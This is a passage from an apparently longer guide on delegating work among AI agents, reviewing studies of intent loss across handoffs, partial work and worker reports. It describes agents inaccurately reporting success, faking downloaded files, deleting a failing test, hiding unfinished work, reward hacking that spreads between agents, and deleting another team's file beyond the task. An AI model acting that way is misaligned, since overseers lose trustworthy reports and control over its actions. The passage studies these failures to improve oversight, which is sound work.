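Losses at successive handoffs add up in a way that a simple formula describes. Suppose each handoff loses a share e of the intent that reaches it. After one handoff, 1 − e remains. The second handoff loses the same share of what is left, so (1 − e)² remains. After k handoffs, the total loss is

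1 − (1 − e)^k

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a loss of 3% per handoff as an example. At that rate, five handoffs would lose 14.1% of the intent, and ten would lose 26.3%. The cloud example has two handoffs, from the finance head to the manager and from the manager to a worker, which would lose 5.9%.

The formula assumes that every handoff loses the same share, which can be checked against the results in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026). Zeng passed briefs containing twelve facts through six handoffs. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to rewrite the whole brief in a set format. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. At a loss of 3% per handoff, 83.3% would have survived.

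A very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost much more. The table compares the formula's prediction with the actual result, using the model's loss at the first handoff as e.

| Format | Facts left after one handoff | Predicted after six | Found after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact | 96.2% | 79.3% | 81.7% |
| JSON, a structured data format, with fixed headings | 80.0% | 26.2% | 75.3% |
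| Lines of labels and values | 76.5% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

The prediction is close for prose and badly wrong for the two structured formats. The small model lost many facts when it converted the prose into a structure, but it only had to do that once, and copying the structure afterward was fairly easy. The instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly was also the best format for the strong model, which lost nothing in six handoffs.

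Agents usually have to do more than copy. Zeng cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), where accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, a loss of roughly a quarter of the remaining accuracy at each. Zeng attributes such losses to stages that transform the content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found a rate of loss between those for copying and for Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi's stages. Leading models of early 2026 damaged documents by an average of 25% over 20 rounds of work, or about 1.4% per round if the loss were even. So e has no single value for AI agents, and a manager that needs one has to measure it on its own kind of task.

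It is also doubtful that errors at different handoffs are independent. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. Reid and colleagues call the resulting risk monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs. In a chain, this means that only some requirements are at risk, and they are at risk at every handoff.

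Suppose a tenth of the requirements look odd or minor, and each handoff has a 30% chance of dropping any one of them, while the other requirements always survive. The average loss at the first handoff is still 3%, but after ten handoffs only 9.7% of the intent is lost, compared with 26.3% in the formula. However, that loss includes 97% of the requirements that looked odd or minor, and the rule about the tax database that the company needs once a year could easily be among them.

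The formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs a loss. If each later agent has a chance r of noticing and restoring a missing requirement, the loss stops growing once it reaches

e / (e + r)

With e at 3% and r at 30%, that ceiling is about 9%, however long the chain is. But an agent can only restore information it can find or work out again, a condition stated in the title of *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026). When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the chain, the wrong name remained at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message gave the right name, so no later agent could have corrected it.

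The assumption I would trust least, if a manager were relying on the formula, is that all losses matter equally.

The directive for the servers worker has eight sentences. If each sentence has a 3% chance of being lost at each handoff, five handoffs lose 14.1% of the text on average, but all eight sentences survive only 30% of the time. The 30% matters far more if the job fails whenever a sentence is missing. Some words also affect the outcome much more than others. In another of Sun and colleagues' tests, restoring only the instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the missing condition left them at 73.4%.

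If every agent reads the original request, each is only one handoff away from it, so the loss stays near e however many agents there are. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested a similar idea by having a series of agents leave notes for their successors. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When agents wrote from the full record, with the same 300-character limit, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest. The paper attributes the loss to agents leaving out observations they don't yet understand, which later agents then can't combine with their own.

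*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) also found that splitting a problem into fixed stages reduced accuracy, by up to 40.5 percentage points. It recommends giving the original problem again to the stage that follows a handoff that loses information. On a set of arithmetic problems, adding filler text of similar length instead recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the benefit came from the problem itself and not from the longer prompt.

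The finance head's request and conditions take up only a few sentences, so the manager can copy them word for word. Sending every worker the manager's whole conversation would fill the workers' context windows with the clutter that delegation is meant to avoid.

### Control loss in firms

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same arithmetic in 1967, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In Williamson's model, each manager has s subordinates, the firm has n levels, and only the people at the lowest level produce anything. A fraction α of each subordinate's work serves the superior's goals. Output is then proportional to

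(αs)^(n − 1)

The bottom level has s^(n − 1) people, and a share α^(n − 1) of their work still serves the goals at the top. That share is the chain formula with e = 1 − α and k = n − 1. Each new level multiplies the workforce, but it also loses some control and adds managers whom the firm has to pay, so at some size another level is no longer worthwhile.

Under this model, managers have a reason to prefer wide teams to deep ones. If each manager can handle ten workers, a directive can reach 1,000 workers in three steps, and a loss of 3% per step compounds to 8.7%. If each can handle only four, it takes five steps and the loss is 14.1%. But a wider team also fills more of each manager's context window with workers' reports.

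In Williamson's firm, instructions have to pass through the levels because the head of a large company can't brief every employee in person. With AI agents, software can easily copy the same few sentences from the user into a thousand context windows. But besides misunderstanding, Williamson's α covers employees who understand an order but pursue their own interests instead, and copying the order word for word doesn't prevent that.

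### When the order doesn't fit the situation

Even people with years of shared training often misjudge what a superior would want. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, tested this in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000). Battalion commanders wrote orders for their company commanders, including a statement of their intent. Shattuck then presented the company commanders with developments that the orders didn't cover. The company commanders' decisions matched what the battalion commanders wanted in only 34% of cases.

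The study doesn't justify using e = 0.66 in the chain formula, because it was small, it deliberately used situations in which following the order wasn't enough, and a decision that differs from the commander's may still be a good one. But its result contrasts sharply with that of Zeng's strong model, which copied almost every fact through six handoffs. Passing on what an order contains is much easier than passing on what its writer would decide next, which is what mission command depends on.

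A worker can repeat a directive accurately and still surprise the manager when something unexpected comes up. To catch such misunderstandings before the work starts, the manager can ask about a specific case, such as what the worker would do with a server that has been idle for five weeks but belongs to the tax department. If the worker says it would switch the server off, the manager can correct the misunderstanding before that happens.

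## Partial work, late work and false reports of completion

Suppose the servers worker has read its directive correctly and knows to leave the tax department's server running. It still has to examine 40 servers, make the changes and report them. It may do only part of this, or finish too late for the result to be useful, and the manager has little evidence of what was done except the worker's own report.

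### Four departures from a directive

A worker stops early when it ends its run with work left to do. If the worker assigned to the servers examines 25 and reports that 15 remain, the manager loses a little time and can resume the worker.

Silent narrowing is worse. The worker examines the same 25 servers but reports on "the servers" as if it had covered them all. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding session in which an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. The agent deleted a test that kept failing, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. Its reasoning mentioned the deleted test, so it hadn't forgotten deleting it.

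A worker can also replace a blocked step with an easier one. If the servers worker can't open the usage records, it might judge each server by its name instead. The report then looks complete because it has an entry for every server, but none of the entries are based on measured usage. A substitute such as last month's bill can still be useful if the worker discloses it, and it may be the best evidence available.

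Finally, a worker may do more than the manager asked, such as deleting the disks of a server it was only supposed to switch off. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Asking a worker whether it completed the full instructions can help distinguish these departures from misreading. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the model typically answered at once that it hadn't. A worker that had misread the directive would more likely have answered yes.

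### Why workers stop early or improvise

One cause of partial work is the effort setting, which developers control. On long tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn too soon. It may list the unfinished parts, offer to carry on, or give up at a routine problem such as a timeout. Anthropic warns that this happens more often at low and medium effort, yet its guide also suggests low effort for fast subagents, so workers are especially likely to run at a setting that encourages early stopping. A person can accept an offer to continue with one word, but when a worker makes the offer, its run ends and the manager has to notice and resume it. Anthropic's remedy is a standing instruction not to stop while work remains.

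The size of the context window also seems to affect when a model stops working. According to Redwood Research, Opus 4.5 often stopped just before filling its 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6, with a million-token window, tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, though the problem was milder. Both models were most likely to skip the harder parts of a job, especially where a program couldn't easily check the result. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often made excuses, such as calling the missing part future work or citing a time limit that didn't exist.

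The account suspects that training taught the models to do this. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for work that looks complete, h points for work that openly admits a gap, and nothing if it catches a hidden gap, which happens with probability d. Hiding the gap then earns more on average when

1 − d > h

If an honest partial result earns half a point, training will favour hiding unfinished work unless graders catch it more than half the time. A penalty for long answers would give agents another reason to stop early.

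This explanation is plausible but speculative. It comes from one person's experience, mostly with unusually difficult jobs that ran unsupervised for a long time. That person also estimated a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

Missing tools are a different problem, because the worker can't do the step however hard it tries. The error usually reaches the model as a short line of text, such as "file not found", among everything else in its context window. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that models often treat such errors as minor glitches and fill in the missing piece themselves. They also point to training that emphasises helpful, complete-looking answers over answers grounded in evidence.

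### What agents reported when their tools were broken

Guo and colleagues borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition compares two judgements of the same run. Let g be the goal, τ the full record of what the agent did, and R its final report. The function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

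Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

In other words, the agent implies that it succeeded when the record shows that it failed. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, but the records often show that the agent had seen the problem. In one case, a search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", but the agent reported a specific dose anyway.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, economics and law, each impossible to complete as instructed. They ran 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and used GPT-5 to judge the reports. None of the instructions encouraged the agents to lie.

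| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was beside it | Using the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
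| The agent had no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Not reporting that it was missing | about 60% | 0% to 82.5% |

When the file didn't exist, the agents saved a fake one without disclosing that it was fake in about 45% of runs. They then answered questions about its contents as though they had downloaded it. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. It always reported that a file didn't exist, but failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception probably explains the better results.

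The researchers then tried to reduce the problem in three models with high rates. The most effective change was telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, which lowered the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing a required answer format, such as a choice from a fixed list, lowered them from 88–95% to 48–73%. When they removed the second task that normally followed the download, agents reported more of the failed downloads but faked files as often as before or slightly more often. Removing hints about the file's contents made little difference.

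A manager can apply the result about formats to its directives. If it asks the worker assigned to the servers for a table with one number per server, the worker has nowhere to write that the usage records wouldn't open. The directive in the cloud example already asks for a list of unexamined servers. It should also give the worker a place to list failed tools and missing files, and tell it to report them instead of estimating.

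These rates don't measure how often a manager will receive a false report, because every task contained an obstacle. If a worker met a broken tool in 5% of its jobs and hid the failure 62.5% of the time, about 3% of its reports would be false. The models also date from 2025, so the experiment is better evidence about which conditions encourage models to hide failures than about how often current models do so.

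### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied delegation from the user's side in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and sorted the failures into 23 types. They counted only problems with how an agent handled a job, not cases where it lacked the ability to do it. A language model did the large-scale sorting. Judged against human labels, about 95% of its positive labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

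In all, 4,367 posts described 6,623 failures. These are the types that bear most closely on partial work:

| What the user complained about | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| It reported actions it never took | 10.3% |
| It worked outside the task | 7.5% |
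| It stopped before the task was done | 4.5% |
| It passed a check but missed the point | 1.9% |

Complaints about agents that kept running without making progress were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that stopped early. A manager therefore needs a limit on time or cost as well as an instruction to persist. Over the 18 months, the share of complaints in the category that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while the share about stopping, idling and waste grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may have begun handing over larger jobs as models got better at following instructions.

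People are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating, and nobody knows how many successful jobs went unmentioned. So the posts can show that a type of failure happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is.

The researchers tested this limit by surveying 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. The researchers then showed each participant scenarios of five types. Every type was familiar to at least one person, but how common a type was among participants was almost unrelated to how common it was on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). The estimates for individual types are rough, since only 14 to 17 people rated each.

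The survey also found that the failures users considered most serious were the ones they considered hardest to notice. This makes complaints an unreliable warning system. A deleted file annoys its owner immediately, but users may never find out that nobody examined a server.

Other collections give different proportions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified reports, of which 43.4% are labelled "overeagerness". The closest category in the Reddit study, working outside the task, accounts for 7.5%. Much of that difference probably comes from the projects' different sources and label definitions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and hid something, so overreach and false reporting can occur in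 the same run.

The delegators in the Reddit study and its survey are people, who often watch the agent work and may know the project well. A manager agent usually sees only the worker's final message, so it will probably miss things a person would catch. But excessive flattery, which 13 of 16 people had experienced, may matter less to a manager that only needs the savings figures.

### How often current models cheat

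Cheating on a task, which researchers call reward hacking, means satisfying the check without doing the job. For example, a worker told to cut the server bill could move the charges to another department's account. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times.

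GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In the same test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model is one of the most important decisions a manager makes about a worker.

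Even a low rate of cheating adds up across a team. If ten workers each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 7.7%. At 8.0% each, it would be 57%.

Other tests suggest that a manager can't count on a worker to admit misconduct. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Opus 4.5, by contrast, readily admitted to unfinished work. Asking takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, but a worker's denial is weak evidence that it did the work properly.

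Rates in real use look much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to search thousands of coding sessions for overselling, defined as leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A case counted as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, so these figures leave out many ordinary exaggerations. The study didn't measure laziness, because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected something it could have done. Silent narrowing may therefore be considerably more common than the figures for overselling suggest.

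The calculation for ten workers also assumed that they cheat independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents don't cheat independently when they can see each other's work. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents saw of their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

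The cheating also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record, the share that cheated again was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rates were 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

This complicates the advice to give workers a shared plan. The contracts worker needs to know which servers will remain, but not how the servers worker reached its savings target. A manager can share the facts that other workers depend on without sharing each worker's methods. If it catches a worker cheating, it should also remove the example from the shared record instead of just marking it as rejected.

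### Waiting for the slowest worker

A synchronous manager waits for every worker before it continues, so its slowest worker determines how long each step takes. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of finishing in 10 minutes and a 10% chance of needing an hour. With n independent workers, the average wait in minutes is

10 + 50 × (1 − 0.9^n)

because the manager waits the extra 50 minutes whenever at least one worker is slow.

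| Workers | Chance that at least one is slow | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 27% | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 65% | 43 minutes |
| 20 | 88% | 54 minutes |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever workers' times vary. Adding workers makes each part smaller but a long wait more likely. A worker that keeps running without making progress would hold up the job forever unless the manager set a deadline.

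An asynchronous manager continues while its workers are still busy. In the example with ten workers, nine reports on average arrive within ten minutes, and the manager can start using them. But it has to keep track of which reports are missing, or it may present a partial result as complete. Claude used to make this mistake, giving users results from background workers that hadn't finished.

The manager's information also gets older while other agents keep changing things. If a fact changes at random moments, r times an hour on average, the chance that it has changed at least once since a worker checked it t hours ago is

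1 − e^(−rt)

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. Suppose the number of running servers changes once every four hours on average. A count has a 4% chance of being out of date after ten minutes and a 22% chance after an hour. A price that the provider changes once a year would almost certainly still be right. Each report should therefore say when the worker looked as well as what it found.

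The manager can decide separately for each worker whether it has to wait for another. For the cloud bill, the manager can run the databases and servers workers at the same time. The contracts worker can collect prices in the meantime, but it can't commit to anything until the servers worker finishes. This is somewhat slower, but it avoids a contract for the wrong number of servers.

### Messages that never arrive

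Some messages are lost rather than delayed. In one session in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent had to interview the user about a software plan and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. Its question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with an empty answer. The agent never mentioned this and instead invented a choice for each question, saved the choices as the user's decisions, and presented a summary. The confused user asked where the answers had come from.

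Any agent that read the file would have found clear, complete instructions that nobody had given. The software should therefore return an error when a reply is empty, and the file should record the source of each decision.

A manager also can't tell from a worker's silence whether the worker is busy, has stopped or never received the directive. A short acknowledgement rules out the last possibility, but acknowledgements can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. No fixed number of confirmations over an unreliable connection can make both sides certain that they agree.

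In practice, the sender repeats the message until it gets an acknowledgement. Each directive needs its own number so the worker can recognise a copy. Otherwise, a worker that receives "buy a one-year contract" twice could treat the copy as new and buy a second contract.

### Orders changed while work is under way

Even when a changed instruction reaches the worker, it may not fully replace the earlier one, because both remain in the worker's context window. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, call the result intent drift. They took tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or querying a database, and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user changed some details and withdrew others. After all the changes, the request was always the same as in the original task.

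Eight models got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right when they received the final request all at once. When the request changed during the conversation, they got 29% to 45% fully right in the mildest version and 18% to 26% in the harshest. The length of the conversation explained little of this drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.734 when neutral messages followed the full request, but 0.469 in conversations of the same length where the request changed.

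Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help either. Two agent programs that compress old messages scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 without compression. A summary can contain both the old value and its replacement, along with conclusions the agent drew from the old value. If the contracts worker calculated a discount for 40 servers, that discount can remain in its notes after the number of servers has changed.

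The researchers had more success with a separate model that kept a list of the current requirements and removed anything that depended on withdrawn ones. This raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the score for a single message. Some of the drop in score apparently comes from the old conversation itself, even when the model has the correct requirements.

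That is a reason to start a new worker after a major change. A new worker with one complete, current directive is in much the same position as the models that received the whole request at once. Starting over loses the old worker's progress, so for a small change the manager may prefer to correct the existing worker by restating the full directive.

The study tested single agents with simulated users, and a manager might change its directives less often or more clearly. The hardest conversations averaged 37 turns, with up to five discarded values for each detail, far more than a competent manager should need. But the main tests were easier than real delegation in one respect, because the models answered only after the last change. A worker may already have acted on the old order and have to undo that work.

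### The contract signed an hour after its withdrawal

Suppose the company's 40 servers cost $1,000 a month each. At 10:00 the manager tells the contracts worker to get a price for a one-year commitment to all 40 and sign if the discount is at least 12%. At 11:00 the servers worker reports that nine servers are idle and can be shut down. The manager immediately withdraws the contract directive. At noon the provider offers a discount of 12.5%, and the contracts worker signs.

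The company now owes $35,000 a month for 40 servers, whether or not it runs them. It needs only 31, which would cost $31,000 without a contract and $27,125 with the same discount. Compared with a discounted contract for 31 servers, the mistake costs $7,875 a month, or $94,500 over the year. The two workers report savings of $9,000 and $5,000, but the bill falls by only $5,000.

The contracts worker did everything in the 10:00 directive and reported it truthfully, so more honest reporting wouldn't have prevented the error. The worker may not have seen the withdrawal in time, because a model reads new text only when the software next calls it. If the worker had started a script that waited for the price and then signed automatically, it wouldn't have read the withdrawal until the script finished. The manager can prevent this by making the quote and the signature separate steps and requiring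 the worker to check for new messages just before it signs.

Alternatively, the worker may have read the withdrawal and continued anyway. "We may need fewer servers, so let's hold off for now" does not cancel the old directive, and the worker could easily read it as a comment about timing. A clearer message would be: "This replaces the 10:00 directive. Do not sign any contract. Get a price for 31 servers and send it to me." Until the worker acknowledges this message, the manager should assume that the old directive is still active and not tell the finance head that the contract is on hold.

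Neither precaution works if the withdrawal never arrives. For that case, the original directive needs an expiry time, such as "Do not sign after 11:30 unless I confirm this again." The worker would then have stopped at noon without receiving any message. But a good offer can lapse if the manager is slow to confirm, so expiry times make most sense for actions that the company can't easily reverse.

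## How the manager uses what workers report

Even if every directive reaches its worker in time and every worker reports honestly and accurately, the manager can still give the finance head a bad answer, because it has to combine three reports into one. The finance head will probably read only the combined report.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a measurement on a set of very hard science questions, where at least one agent had the right answer in 95.5% of cases but the system's final answer was right in only 87.4%. In about 8% of cases, then, the system gave a wrong answer even though an agent had the right one. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice.

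### What a report leaves out

Developers use delegation partly to keep the workers' material out of the manager's context window. With a large team, the manager couldn't read it all anyway. Ten workers that each fill a 200,000-token window hold 2 million tokens in total, nearly twice the capacity of GPT-6 Astra. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a manager that did observe everything would have no reason to delegate. The manager's own report can be even shorter than the workers' reports. In *Hermes* (2026), which solves problems through repeated delegation, the delegating agent may add at most two concise lines of explanation to its final answer.

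A report can also leave out how sure the worker was. The servers worker might be 99% sure that one server is idle and only 55% sure about another. If it lists both as "idle", the manager can't tell which judgment is doubtful. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that a tidy format makes a doubtful decision seem more credible. They propose attaching a trace of the model's internal state to each handoff. In a test with a very small model, this trace conveyed uncertainty better than a numerical score or a written statement did. But the method needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. Most managers will have to rely on workers to write down their doubts, and pass those doubts on.

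### Three senior jobs

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle material from subordinates. Its benchmark, RI-Bench, uses real cases from three institutions whose rules give the senior person a clear duty.

| Setting | Duty of the senior agent | What the researchers planted | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | Weigh the reviewers' arguments instead of counting votes | Three vague reviews against the conference's real decision and one detailed review for it | Deciding with the vague majority |
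| US Supreme Court | Check the lawyers' statements against the record | A false procedural fact in one side's argument | Stating the false fact as true |
| UK parliamentary inquiry | Report the witnesses' evidence with its limits | Two limitations on a claim by each of two witnesses | Citing the claim without either limitation |

The researchers fixed the material in advance, then made one controlled change to it to see how that affected the senior agent's output. They ran eight models over 12,392 episodes in total. The agents could open and search the files but not change them, and in a typical episode they opened every file. Most of the failures therefore came from how the agents used the material, not from leaving it unread.

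When the senior agents could look up the answer, they repeated the planted error as fact in only 111 of 3,832 court rulings (2.9%). This result may overstate how well the agents check, because the models could have remembered these famous cases from training. The task also required them to begin with what the lower court had held, and most of the errors were about that kind of fact.

Most rulings stated the correct fact, and only 9% pointed out the lawyer's mistake when the agents had no list of duties. That is enough for a ruling, but if a manager corrects a worker's error without saying so, the finance head won't know that the rest of that worker's report may need checking.

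### Following a weak majority

Agents did much worse at weighing arguments. For each of 118 papers, an agent acting as area chair read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, then made a recommendation. A second agent, acting as program chair, read all of this and made the final decision. The program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions, with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

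The reviews account for only part of this disagreement. When Xie and colleagues showed the models only the paper, the models disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points. The figure is 47 points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Opus 5, which disagreed with the conference just as often without the reviews. These are net effects, because the detailed review pulled in the opposite direction.

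Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made almost no difference, but the size of the majority mattered a lot. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents followed a vague majority in 28% of decisions at two against one, 53% at three against one and 62% at four against one. When two detailed reviews faced two vague ones, agents favoured the detailed side more than their reading of the paper alone would explain. This suggests that agents respond to the quality of an argument, but that enough vague reviewers can outweigh it.

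Following a majority is often sensible. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability p, their errors are independent, and nothing else favours either answer. If m reviewers support one answer and n support the other, the odds that the m reviewers are right are

(p / (1 − p))^(m − n) to 1

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and they split three to one, the odds that the majority is right are about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. But if the three who agree are copies of one model that always make the same mistake, their reviews count as one and the odds fall to even. A manager whose workers all run on the same model should therefore give their agreement much less weight than three independent opinions.

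It isn't clear that the models should have sided with the detailed reviewer. In a pilot on four papers, two machine-learning specialists found that reviewer's individual points accurate more often, but one specialist judged the majority's side better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. The paper-only comparison is therefore more informative than the 48% figure, because it shows that the reviews changed the models' decisions, whichever side was right.

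Models can also give in to peers who agree with each other but offer no arguments. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four models answer questions, see the answers of six simulated peers and then answer again. When the peers were split, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers helped less, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of that gap is probably because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. The models were also small and old, and the peers had no authority over one another, so the exact rates may not apply to a modern manager.

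### How caveats disappear

In the parliamentary setting, witnesses limited their claims, for example by giving a sample size or restricting the finding to one region. The committee chairs dropped both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited. The rate was 20% for Opus 5 and 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

The same thing could easily happen with the cloud bill. The servers worker might write, "Nine servers are idle, but one belongs to the tax department and I could see only five weeks of records." If the manager tells the finance head only that the company can save $9,000 a month by switching off nine idle servers, the numbers match the report, but the company may lose a server it needs for its yearly tax return.

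The rates are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as keeping a limitation. Across all the parliamentary reports, including those from agents that had a list of their duties, the loss rate was 39% according to the automatic labels. It would have been between 14% and 83%, depending on which of three human annotators the researchers followed. The differences between models are more reliable, since the same labelling method was used for all of them.

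Agents seem to lose more information when they merge reports. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a piece of information, often a constraint on the work, marked it with a unique code, and tracked whether the code reached the other agents. The table shows how often an agent received the code and left it out of its own message.

| Model | Agents in a chain | Agents merging several messages |
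|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% |

In one task, an agent had to combine messages from two others. One message labelled a rule about approved software sources a "Critical Security Constraint", but the agent left the rule out of its otherwise complete deployment plan. Stronger models would probably lose less information, and the test counted information as lost whenever the exact code was missing. But a manager faces the same difficulty, because only one of its three reports will include a caveat about the tax server.

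The manager can keep a caveat from getting lost by putting it in the same sentence or table row as the number it qualifies. For example, it can write "Eight idle servers, saving $8,000, and a ninth that may be needed for the tax return," which is hardly longer than the version without the caveat.

### Telling the manager its duties

Xie and colleagues also ran the cases with the senior agent's duties added to its instructions, for example telling the program chair to decide independently and to override a recommendation that merely counted votes. The table shows rates without and with these duties. The middle column comes from an easier version of the peer-review cases, in which three detailed reviews supported the conference's real decision and one vague review opposed it.

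| Model | Followed the vague majority | Agreed with the detailed majority | Dropped both limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% → 19% | 98% → 92% | 20% → 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% → 25% | 99% → 84% | 34% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% → 29% | 97% → 86% | 48% → 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% → 33% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% → 27% | 99% → 100% | 60% → 61% |
| All eight models | 48% → 28% | 99% → 91% | 47% → 33% |

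Such a short addition is worth trying, but it had side effects. Agreement with the detailed majority fell from 99% to 91%, so some agents had become less willing to follow any majority, even a well-argued one. GLM-5.3 did not have this problem. Even with the duties, the models benefited from good reviews, since they agreed with the conference only 66% of the time when they saw the paper alone.

The duties also led committee chairs to cite more of the witnesses' claims, 55% instead of 46%. Among the 723 claims that agents cited under both sets of instructions, the rate of lost limitations still fell from 46% to 33%, so most of the drop didn't come from citing different claims. The improvement disappears, however, under one annotator's reading of the labels. In court, the duties left the rate of adopted errors at about 3%, but the share of rulings in which the judge pointed out the lawyer's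 mistake rose from 9% to 25%.

A generally capable model still needs to be tested in this role. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an index of general capability, but without the duties it had the worst average across the three settings.

Adding a second senior agent, the program chair, made almost no difference. In the cases with a vague majority, its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 episodes. With the duties, it matched in 891 of 939, and one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 28 of the 48 disagreements. The program chair had the paper and all the reviews, so it could have reached its own view. If a manager follows a weak majority, an agent placed above it will probably approve the result.

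### Advisers who disagree

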